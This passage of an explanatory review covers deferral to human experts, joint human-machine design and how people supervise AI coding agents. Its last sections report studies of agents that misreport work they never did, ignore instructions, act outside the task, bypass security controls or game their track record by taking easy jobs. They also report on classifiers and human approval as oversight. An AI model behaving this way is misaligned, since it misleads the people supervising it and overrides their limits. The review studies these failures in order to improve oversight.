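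The random choices would be a problem in many workplaces. In the Reuters experiment, the system chose at random for about half of the first 400 stories and about 3% of the last ones. A random choice could assign a story a random topic or consult a random expert. A misfiled news story does little harm, but a clinic could never issue random diagnoses, so it would have to limit the random choices to which doctor reads a scan.

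### What one expert's answer reveals about another

A system needs fewer trials if it can learn about other experts by consulting one. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with forecasts in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. At each step, the system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for one expert's. Before it starts, it studies an archive of all the experts' forecasts for the same dates to learn how those forecasts move together.

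Suppose forecasters A and B both tend to predict too little warming in spring. If the system consults A and the forecast is lower than expected, it should also lower its estimate of what B would have said:

**New estimate for B = old estimate + (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × (A's forecast − expected forecast)**

The variance in the uncertainty about B falls by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of it, and one of 0.3 removes only 9%. The "switching" in the title refers to the assumption that conditions move between a few hidden regimes, each with its own relationships among the experts. The system updates the probability of each regime as new observations arrive, then chooses the option with the lowest expected squared error plus fee.

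Montreuil and colleagues compared this method with eight others on temperature records from three cities. Lower costs are better.

| City | Switching method | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Jena | 2.502 | 2.768 |
| Melbourne | 2.321 | 2.360 |

The improvement is almost 10% in Jena but less than 2% in the other two cities. In Delhi, where there was a fee for consulting an expert, the system did so on only 8 of 472 days. It always did so in the other cities, where advice was free. When the researchers gradually raised the fee in Jena, the system consulted the expert less often and eventually stopped.

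The "experts" were four regression models with fixed coefficients, so fatigue and learning couldn't affect them, and their relative accuracy changed only with the weather. The setting also made the task easier because the actual temperature becomes known whichever expert made the forecast. The system therefore gets new evidence at every step, even if it consults none of the experts, and the method can work without random trials. A hospital might find an archive of scans that had each been read by several radiologists, but it wouldn't learn every patient's true condition the next day.

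### Cases that the expert never sees

In most work of this kind, a system observes an expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends to that expert. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. In the shift example, suppose the expert takes a break after the bad second half and returns to 83% accuracy. The system has stopped deferring, so it gets no new answers from the expert and may keep all the cases indefinitely. The ferry captain who stopped using the repaired autopilot made the same mistake with the roles reversed.

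Mou and colleagues suggest the obvious remedy, which is to send the expert occasional test cases. If the system sends 5% of cases to an expert who is still at 72%, it loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, much less than the three points it gains once it knows that the expert is back at 83%. But at 100 cases an hour, the system would take ten hours to collect 50 test answers, by which time the shift is over. Even with those answers, it would confuse an 83% expert with a 72% one about one time in six. Test cases can reveal a skill that has faded over months, but fatigue comes and goes too fast for them, so the system has to rely mainly on the usual daily pattern.

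Case selection can also make a steady expert look worse. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and reads equal numbers of each, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%. If a new system takes over the easy cases, the expert's overall accuracy falls to 70%. If the system treated this drop as fatigue, it would start taking away the hard cases too. To avoid this error, it has to compare the expert's results only across cases of similar difficulty. Mou and colleagues' simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases, so their main experiments could not reveal this problem.

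### When the right answer comes late or never

Even for the cases it defers, the system needs to know whether the expert was right. Mou and colleagues tested what happens when that feedback is late, wrong or missing. For the worker whose accuracy declined sharply, prompt feedback on deferred photographs added 0.36 percentage points. The gain fell to 0.15 points when feedback arrived only every ten photographs, 0.27 when 30% of the reported outcomes were wrong, and 0.25 when only a quarter of them arrived. Delay reduced the gain most because late feedback reflected how the worker had performed several photographs earlier.

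Delays in cancer screening are far longer than ten images. A missed cancer may be found only at a later examination, too late to help the system judge the radiologist's current tiredness. Outcomes were missing at random in Mou and colleagues' test, but in a hospital they are missing mostly after normal findings, which usually don't lead to further tests as suspicious ones do. The system would therefore receive data on many of the false alarms but few of the missed cancers, and could favour a radiologist who misses cancers.

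Using the model's own answer in place of the truth would be worse. Every time an expert corrected the model, the system would record the correction as the expert's error and become less likely to defer similar cases.

An algorithm could also estimate the expert's state without waiting for outcomes. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018) models how stress changes a supervisor's decisions, so that a controller can divide jobs between the person and the automation. In the model, the supervisor weighs several cues, and a number called the gain sets how strongly attention concentrates on the most reliable one. Concentrating on one cue saves time but ignores information. With two cues that are right 80% and 60% of the time, a gain of 1 divides attention 55 to 45, and a gain of 10 divides it 88 to 12.

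A model like this could warn of a decline before any mistake occurs. But stress is only an indirect measure of accuracy, as workload was in adaptive automation. People perform best under moderate stress, so the system would need an estimate of the best level for the person on duty.

### When the model drifts too

The time-dependent rule allows for changes in the expert, but Mou and colleagues assume that the task and the model stay the same. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but the system still uses the 80% figure. It sends cases from the first half of the shift to the expert and gives the second half to the model, so it gets 76.5% of cases right. Sending everything to the expert would get 77.5%. The rule was better than either party alone before the model's accuracy fell, but it is now worse than using the expert for the whole shift, even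 with the expert's fatigue.

The model's confidence is a poor warning, because it can be just as high for images unlike those the model learned from. The systems of Dang and colleagues and of Montreuil and colleagues are better protected because they keep adjusting their own predictions as outcomes arrive, but they still depend on those outcomes. A software update is easier to handle than a new scanner, because the hospital can run the new version on stored cases with known answers and relearn the deferral rule before anyone uses that version.

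Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rates the expert as unreliable takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight at a time when the model may be wrong. They want experts to remain able to override it. They also warn that an employer could use the running record of an expert's mistakes to monitor staff, and would restrict the record's use to deferral decisions.

### What deferral does to the expert

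The experts in the three 2026 papers were simulations, recorded answers or regression models, so none of the experiments could show how deferral changes a person's skill. Deferral could help or harm it, because an expert who receives mainly difficult cases gets more practice at them but also has a more tiring day and sees fewer ordinary cases for comparison. The mix of cases can also influence judgement. The Norwegian data suggest that radiologists become less inclined to raise an alarm after a long run of normal mammograms, so a run of suspicious ones might make them more inclined to do so. The system would then be using an h learned from an expert who read every case, although the expert now reads only the cases passed on.

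The deferral rule also doesn't account for lost practice, which was the ferry captain's problem when he docked only in fog. In the shift example, the rule halves the number of cases the expert reads. If that lowers the expert's accuracy in the first half of the shift from 83% to 79%, the model becomes the better choice all day and the system stops deferring to the expert.

A hospital could prevent this by sending the expert a random tenth of all cases, regardless of the rule. With the expert 79% accurate and the model 80% accurate, this would add one error per 1,000 cases. The expert would keep reading a normal mix of cases, and the system would get a fair sample of the expert's work, including the easy cases it would otherwise have kept.

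## Should designers support joint work instead of dividing tasks?

A hospital that sends its radiologist a random tenth of all scans is correcting a side effect of how it divided the work. Critics of function allocation think moving work between people and machines nearly always has such side effects. Some of them want designers to spend less effort dividing tasks and more helping people and machines do the same task together.

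### The substitution myth

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued against the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise affecting how the system works. The ferry captain is a counterexample. In fog, the captain succeeds 85% of the time when steering from the start, but only 60% of the time when taking over from the autopilot halfway through. The captain and the fog are the same in both cases, but letting the autopilot steer first makes the captain's task harder.

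Moving work to a machine creates new work, because somebody has to make sure the machine is working properly. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* proposes a template for engineers' system models that includes this supervision. Suppose docking by hand takes ten minutes of the captain's attention. With the autopilot, the captain spends one minute checking the camera and six watching the approach, so the autopilot saves three minutes rather than ten.

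The company may then use those three minutes to shorten the stop at each quay. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, cite a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. They also contrast other promised benefits of automation with what happens in practice. For example, operators have to learn how the machine behaves, although buyers expect them to need less knowledge.

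In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) concluded that dividing tasks quantitatively between people and machines does not work, because automation qualitatively changes how people work. They thought designers should instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

Their conclusion goes too far. The shipyard could measure the captain's fall from 85% to 60% by testing takeovers. The mistake is to predict how the new arrangement will perform from figures measured under the old one. Some substitutions also change very little. For example, a thermostat replaces a person who kept turning the heating up and down, and it needs almost no supervision until it goes out of adjustment.

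There is a second argument for joint work, which doesn't depend on side effects. If each task goes to one party, the best possible result is E[max(h, m)], or 93 successful dockings in 100 on the ferry. Let j(t, c) be the probability of success when both parties work on the task at once. Joint work is better when:

**j(t, c) > max(h(t, c), m(t, c))**

Suppose the captain steers in fog while the computer reads out the distance to the quay, and this raises the captain's success rate from 85% to 95%. The ferry then docks successfully 19 times out of 20 in fog and 95 times out of 100 overall, two more than perfect switching could achieve. But the success rate of joint work (j) can also be lower than both the person's (h) and the machine's (m). At Nagoya, the pilot and the autopilot controlled the aircraft's path at the same time and counteracted each other.

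### The un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, rewrote the Fitts list to show what people and machines need from each other. According to this "un-Fitts list", machines have little sensitivity to context and recognise change only within the categories they were built to use, so they need people to keep them suited to the situation, keep them stable when the world changes and repair those categories. People notice context and anomalies well but often perceive their work through instruments, so they build machines to keep them informed and to correct what they perceive.

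The list is a better guide than its predecessor to what a display or control should do, but its descriptions are just as open to dispute. It rates people highly at recognising anomalies, yet people in Parasuraman's experiments missed many faults when they had other tasks to do. It rates machines low on adaptability, but that judgement dates from 2002, and recent models do well on tests that require exploring unfamiliar environments. As machines improve, they may need less of the help on the list, though help can be worthwhile even when it isn't strictly needed.

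### What a joint activity requires

The theory behind these proposals comes from Herbert Clark's work on language. In a *joint activity*, what each party does depends on what the other does, over a sustained series of actions. Clark compared playing a solo with playing a duet. The notes may be the same, but a musician in a duet also has to follow the other player and be easy to follow.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended this to teams at work in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). Team members must be able to predict one another's attitudes and actions, which requires *common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Their agreement to work together is usually unspoken. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that partners rely on subtle signals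 to show whether they are still taking part.

The captain of the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco disconnected the autopilot without any signal that it had been correcting for a failed engine. A human co-pilot doing the same job would probably have mentioned the correction before handing over the controls.

Christoffersen and Woods thought a machine needed two basic features to be a good team member. It had to be *observable*, so that people could see what it was doing and what it would do next, and *directable*, so that they could redirect it easily when they saw a need. Johnson and colleagues later made prediction a separate requirement and turned all three into a design method called Coactive Design.

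### How Coactive Design works

The method starts from *capacity*, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot fetching a can of soda needs the skills to find the refrigerator, open it and recognise the can. If its battery is nearly empty, it lacks the capacity for the job even though it has those skills. Capacity, like suitability, therefore depends on the situation.

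A party is *dependent* when it lacks some of the capacity an activity requires. Johnson and colleagues use *interdependence* for the relationships that parties rely on to manage such dependencies. For example, a blind person depends on a guide dog to find a safe path. This creates a new dependency, because the dog needs the person to tell it where to go. A designer who adds a helper therefore has to check what the helper will need.

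Interdependence is required, or *hard*, when nobody can do the job without help, as when a robot has to move something too heavy for it to lift. It is optional, or *soft*, when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they manage the optional kind. They base this on their own experience and give no measurements.

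To support either kind, each party has to be observable, predictable and directable enough for the other. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Terrence Fong's robot, which could avoid obstacles but couldn't always determine whether it could drive over one. Fong had it send a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The operator could observe the obstacle, rely on the robot to send the question before it went on, and direct it by answering. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

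Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so Johnson and colleagues don't recommend making everything visible. In their model, the operator and the robot can each observe, predict and direct the other. A robot may have to keep track of what the operator is doing, and may influence the operator with a warning.

### Filling in the table

Designers using the method fill in an *interdependence analysis table*. They divide the job into small tasks and list the capacities each task requires. They then list possible team arrangements, each with one party as the performer and the others in support. Finally, they colour each cell according to what that party can contribute.

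| Colour | Party performing the task | Party supporting the performer |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity for it | Can't help |

The designer reads the performer's and supporter's colours together. If the performer is green and the supporter is red, the performer has to work alone. If both are yellow, help is optional but may prevent failures. An orange performer needs an orange supporter, for example when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier object.

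Johnson and colleagues used the table for a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up a hose. The remote operator saw the scene only through the robot's sensors. Four parts of the job show how the assessment led to different designs.

| Part of the job | Robot | Operator | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Can't do it | Finds it easy | The operator marks the hose on the screen |
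| Carrying out each footstep | Has to do it | Can contribute little, because signals arrive too late | Engineers concentrate on making the walking program reliable |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Either can do it, and each can help the other |
| Checking the grip | Can't do it | Needs a good view of the hand | The operator can look at a three-dimensional model from any angle |

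The designers then worked out what each party had to observe, predict and direct. To mark the hose, the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in the camera image. If the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. To direct the arm, the operator moved a virtual copy of it, which changed from green to red when the real arm could not reach the copy's position.

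Supporting two ways of positioning the hand can raise reliability considerably. Suppose the robot and the operator each succeed 80% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. If one tries whenever the other fails, together they succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But if both fail because the virtual hose is in the wrong place, a second attempt hardly helps. They also need to be able to recognise the first failure, which here depends on the operator's view of the hand.

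The table has some of the Fitts list's weaknesses. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 55% of the time are both marked yellow, so the colours don't show which of two yellow performers should go first. The colours also record an assessment made at one stage of development. Johnson and colleagues say the table must change with the design, but a finished table won't show that a sensor has become unreliable or an operator has tired. The method helps with such changes only if the designers have kept a second way of working and made the problem visible.

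### What happened when the team automated the grasp

The hose project was also an example of the substitution myth. The engineers recorded the actions of a successful grasp and lift as a script and had the robot replay it. The replay failed many times because the robot could not check its own grip, and automating the task had removed the operator's chance to check it.

They then let the operator step through the script and see each action before it happened. The operator could now catch a bad grip, but after one failure still had to abandon the script and record another. In the final version, the robot did much of the work by itself, while the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

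### The 2013 robotics challenge

The team used this system in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition for software to control a disaster-response robot. All 26 teams operated the same simulated robot, an Atlas with 28 powered joints. Its three tasks were to walk over mud, hills and debris, to connect a hose and open a valve, and to drive a car. Each team had five runs at each task, with 30 minutes per run, and did not know the details of the runs beforehand. Signals took at least half a second over the network.

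The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which included several of the paper's authors, came first with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. The top two teams' robots each fell 12 times, so fewer falls do not explain the winners' lead over the runner-up. DARPA limited communication to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. The winning team accepted a penalty for using more communication, and placed fourth on communication use among the nine teams in the published results.

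The operator used 50 scripts across the five hose runs, and half ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run to check them, and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another method.

Recovery matters a great deal when a job has many steps. If a run uses ten scripts, and each has a 16% chance of failing with no possibility of recovery, only about 17% of runs will succeed (0.84¹⁰). This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every script is essential and that failures are independent, but it shows why a fairly reliable script was not enough.

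The arm controls show that a feature can be valuable even if people rarely use it. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five runs without joint control. If each of the 15 runs was worth four points, those three were worth up to 12. The team finished 13 points ahead of the runner-up, so joint control may have accounted for nearly all of its lead.

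### What a competition can show

Every team in the contest used the same simulated robot, so nobody could win by building better hardware, and the hidden details made it harder to prepare a fixed routine for every run. A team using Coactive Design did very well under these conditions.

The contest results don't show how much of the success came from the method, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and experience with walking robots. Other teams' operators helped their robots too, so the contest did not compare joint work with full automation. The usage figures all come from five runs of one task by one team, so they don't show how the same operators would have done with a different design.

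Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. They credit it with making the process repeatable and saving effort during their nine months of preparation. For instance, they decided not to build a program to recognise the hose, because the operator would always do it more reliably.

The institute's later results provide some support for the method outside simulation. In the contest's 2015 finals, its team came second with a physical Atlas robot. The winners, from South Korea, completed the same eight tasks about six minutes faster with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. As evidence for the method, the finals had the same weakness as the simulation results, and this time the teams' robots also differed.

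An earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2012) showed that design choices of this kind can affect a team's performance. That result supports the premise of Coactive Design, but it doesn't show that the table leads designers to better choices. To test that directly, researchers could give similar groups of engineers the same robot and deadline, have only some of the groups use the table, and compare the systems they built.

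### Six objections to levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues blame the ten-level scale for much of designers' neglect of joint work. In 2011, they made six objections to it:

1. The scale mixes different kinds of function. Choosing an action is part of the task, but approving somebody else's choice is a form of teamwork.
2. The levels don't form a clear order. A computer that only narrows the options has great influence if the person can't find out what it left out.
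3. Autonomy depends on the context, as the cars in the Urban Challenge showed.
4. The scale encourages designers to think of work as a sequence. At level 6, the computer gives the person time to stop it, so the person must be watching while it works.
5. Future machines will need to be good at teamwork, and a scale of independence doesn't describe that.
6. The scale gives designers little guidance beyond building one system, trying it and then building another.

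The second objection seems the most damaging, because a scale has to put its levels in order. At level 6, the computer can do the whole task by itself, so in one sense it is fully autonomous. But in Johnson and colleagues' version of that level, it acts only after the person asks it to, so in another sense it has no autonomy. The fifth objection is weaker, since a scale can be useful without covering everything.

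As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues listed what the person and the computer need from each other at each step of level 6. Suppose a designer lets the computer go from finding the options to choosing one without waiting for a request. By the usual reading, this makes the system more autonomous. Their analysis shows that the person also loses the chance to see the options and influence the choice.

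### The replies

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over how to define them. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, its task force agreed unanimously that the definitions were irrelevant to the real problems. The task force objected in particular that a mission consists of many functions, and that the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change over time.

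Researchers took up the dispute in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. David Kaber, who had developed another scale of levels of automation with Endsley, acknowledged that the experimental results were inconsistent but wanted to refine the levels rather than discard them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, he considered them handy and the best tool researchers could offer designers until someone produced a replacement. He also pointed out that SAE, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, had adopted levels for automated driving.

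Sheridan, Endsley and Wickens also replied in that issue. Endsley defended the level of automation as a central design choice, and Wickens defended the framework he had developed with Parasuraman and Sheridan. The best evidence for their position is the 2014 meta-analysis that supported the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected to the meta-analysis's reliance on students and examined the four studies in it that used other participants. The correlation between automation and routine performance was −0.816 in one study, 0 in two and 1 in the last. These results vary too much for a designer to rely on, but four studies are too few to show that no general pattern exists.

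Experience in industry supports Jamieson and Skraaning's case. Several airlines based policies on a fixed ladder of automation levels, then dropped those policies after using them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle on or off separately, which gives eight combinations. Nobody can say whether a flight with only the autopilot on is at a higher level than one with only the automatic throttle on. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

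Levels of automation are still useful as a rough description. A regulator may need a short way to distinguish cars whose drivers must watch the road from cars whose drivers don't have to. But SAE's scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which act on the car's speed or steering. An engineer deciding how these systems should work with the driver needs much more detail than the scale provides.

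### Is the machine a teammate?

Supporters of joint work often call the machine a teammate. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs collaborative skills. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argue that a person who does excellent work alone but can't coordinate with anyone is a burden on a fast-moving project.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the comparison. He thinks it encourages designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools, and obscures people's responsibility for what machines do. He also argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override any setting.

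Bradshaw and colleagues agree with Shneiderman about responsibility, writing that only people can be responsible for the consequences and decide how much authority a machine gets. The features that won the robotics challenge would also suit Shneiderman, because the operator controls the movable view, the virtual arm and the editable script. Much of this dispute is therefore about the word "teammate", and a designer could follow Coactive Design without calling the machine a teammate.

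The disagreement about goals is more substantial. *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of a US National Academies report, discusses the report's claim that team members need a shared mental model. This suggests that their goals should align, but the report's committee admitted that the meaning of goal alignment was unclear. Soldiers and pilots in the same operation, for instance, may have different immediate goals. The hose task largely avoided this problem because everyone wanted the hose connected. The problem did arise with Chiou's robot, which tried to reach its destination while the operator wanted to stop and read a hazard sign.

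Jamieson and Skraaning also warn against replacing levels of automation with teamwork as the single idea that governs every design. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide two questions that calling the automatic agents teammates doesn't settle. The first was whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that represented them all. The second was whether one operator should communicate with an agent privately or the whole crew should follow the exchange.

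### The cost of overlapping abilities

Supporting joint work usually means building more than one way to do a task. The hand-positioning design needed a robot that could place its own hand, an operator who could do it remotely, and ways for each to help the other. Engineers have to test every method and the transitions between them, and a change to one method can affect the rest. Klein and colleagues listed controlling the costs of joint activity as one of their ten challenges for automation. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address these costs directly, though they expect the table to help designers focus on the relationships that matter most.

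Allocation research has moved towards weighing such drawbacks too. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, which concluded that allocating functions basically means exploring the trade-offs between alternatives. On this view, designers should compare joint work with other options, and it won't always be the best one.

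A simple test is whether the extra successes are worth more than they cost. On the ferry, having the computer read out distances in fog adds two successful dockings in every 100. If a failed docking costs the company 500 euros and the ferry docks 2,000 times a year, the feature saves 20,000 euros a year. It would be worth building for 50,000 euros if it lasted more than two and a half years. If fog were ten times rarer, recovering the 50,000 euros would take 25 years.

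That calculation leaves out training. An operator who controls individual joints for one arm command in a hundred gets little practice at it. The contest team needed that skill for only 56 hours, but a company that wants to keep a second way of working available for years has to pay for regular practice as well as the equipment.

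## How well does the supervisory model fit people who direct AI agents?

Unlike the team that won the robotics challenge, people who direct AI agents usually can't list what the machine can and can't do before deciding how a person should help it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model. It accepts a goal in ordinary words, chooses its own methods and carries out many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A user may write only "fix the booking page", and the agent works out which files to change.

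Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the arrangement still resembles Sheridan's analogy of a manager and staff. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. A language model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are rough.

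People who direct AI agents know much less about what the machine can do than supervisors of earlier automation did. The pilots Inagaki describes knew that the autopilot couldn't land on Runway 19. But an AI agent accepts almost any request, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that its abilities are too uneven for success at one task to predict success at the next.

A user can manage without that knowledge if checking is cheap. Suppose a job takes w minutes by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes r minutes, and the user does the job by hand whenever the attempt fails. With m as the agent's chance of success, the user spends r + (1 − m) × w minutes on average, which is less than w when:

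**m > r ÷ w**

If a job takes 60 minutes by hand and checking the agent's work takes 10, the agent is worth trying when its chance of success is above one in six. If checking takes 50 minutes, the chance has to be above five in six. The calculation assumes that the check finds every fault and that a failed attempt does no damage. A bad draft of a program is harmless until somebody runs it, but an email to the wrong customer can do damage as soon as the agent sends it.

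### From five stages to seven

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied how developers organise this kind of supervision. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the work. They used the diagrams and recordings to revise Sheridan's five stages into seven.

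| Sheridan's stage | Stages for coding agents | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | Wrote down goals, limits and criteria for success |
| Teach, before the work | Part of Plan | Gave the agent the plan as written |
| Monitor, during the work | Monitor and Wait | Watched the agent, or left it running |
| Monitor, checking the result | Review | Read the changes, ran tests, tried the feature |
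| Intervene | Teach and Manual Fix | Sent a correction, or changed the code themselves |
| Learn | Update Assets | Wrote lessons into files for later tasks |

Planning and the first round of teaching became one step because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary prose. This saves work but removes the safeguard of having to specify every point, as a pilot does when typing a route into the flight computer. A developer can leave gaps in the plan, which the agent fills by guessing. One participant said that such guesses became visible only at the review.

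Participants departed furthest from Sheridan's model while an agent was working, when the supervisor is supposed to monitor the machine. Some used the time to instruct another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Not monitoring can be sensible. Suppose an agent works for an hour and has a one-in-five chance of going wrong at the start. Watching throughout would save at most 12 minutes of the agent's time on average, but would take an hour of the developer's. Watching may be worth the hour if the agent can do something irreversible in that time.

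When nobody watches the agent work, the developer judges its work at review. A developer who finds a fault can send the agent a correction or fix the code by hand. A manual fix is a trade of control, but the agent has usually stopped by then, so the developer, unlike the crew of flight 447, has time to diagnose the problem before taking over.

Finally, Sheridan's supervisor remembers the lessons, but these developers often put them in instruction files that the agent reads before its next task. The agent can then avoid repeating a mistake even if the developer forgets it. But a rule that corrects one model's recurring errors may be useless or harmful after an update, so somebody has to maintain the files.

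Park and colleagues also applied their stages to 102 discussions on Reddit. In a first sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, 74 about waiting, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. The counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Some developers had handed much of the reviewing to other agents, for instance by having models from different companies check each other's work.

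The study covered nineteen people doing 40-minute tasks, so it can't show how people supervise agents on projects that last for months. Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams look more like it. The differences from the model are more convincing because participants drew them after seeing it. The study didn't measure whether any way of supervising produced better code.

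### How delegation to agents fails

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out tasks that were beyond the agent's ability. They built initial categories from 120 posts, used a language model to search for missing ones, and then had the model classify all the posts. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which they sorted into 23 types and seven groups.

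| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common type in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding surer than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
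| Exposing private information | 2.5% | The group has one type |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | The group has one type |

Checked against posts labelled by two researchers, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it found only about 66% of the labels it should have assigned. A larger problem is that people post about what annoys them, so Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the failure types and said whether they had experienced them. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many users had experienced it. Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

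The survey also found that the types people rated as most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. Only five of 17 people had experienced such a bypass, but others may have experienced one without knowing, and a survey of users cannot count those cases.

Misreporting is a particular problem for Sheridan's model because the supervisor learns about the work largely through the computer. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. Flight 447's instruments gave false readings of the outside world, but an agent can also misreport its own work. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary therefore hasn't checked the work, and has to look at the files or run independent tests.

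### How users change with experience

Usage data show that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder reports that this rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic notes that some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default.

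Experienced users may have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and interrupting. More interruptions wouldn't prove that they pay closer attention, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that the interruption rate stayed stable over time, at between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, but that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Most correction therefore seems to come after the agent has answered, as in the loop from review to teaching that Park and colleagues describe.

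Asking people to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test attention directly, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

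An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. On this evidence, a person who approves each step adds almost nothing to the machine's check. However, Anthropic sells the product. The testers may also have been less careful because they weren't protecting their own projects. And the comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it leaves out harmless ones that the classifier blocked by mistake. These limitations less easily explain the fall during the session, which resembles the results of monitoring experiments in the 1990s.

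People who review finished code show a milder version of this trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, but better agents would produce the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers missed.

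### Matching, monitoring and reassigning

If people are poor at watching agents, software could do more of the watching. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a system in which a person or an agent can delegate to people or agents and change the arrangement during the work.

The delegator first splits the job until somebody can verify the result of each part. This lowers r in the formula above. Agents and people then bid for the parts, offering certificates of their skills and records of past work. The delegator weighs reliability against cost, speed and privacy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy jobs, so they prefer a separate credential for each skill over a single score.

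The delegator and the bidder agree on monitoring before work starts. A cheap, routine part may need only a check of the result, while a long or critical one calls for tracking the intermediate steps. Several events can then prompt the delegator to reconsider who does the work:

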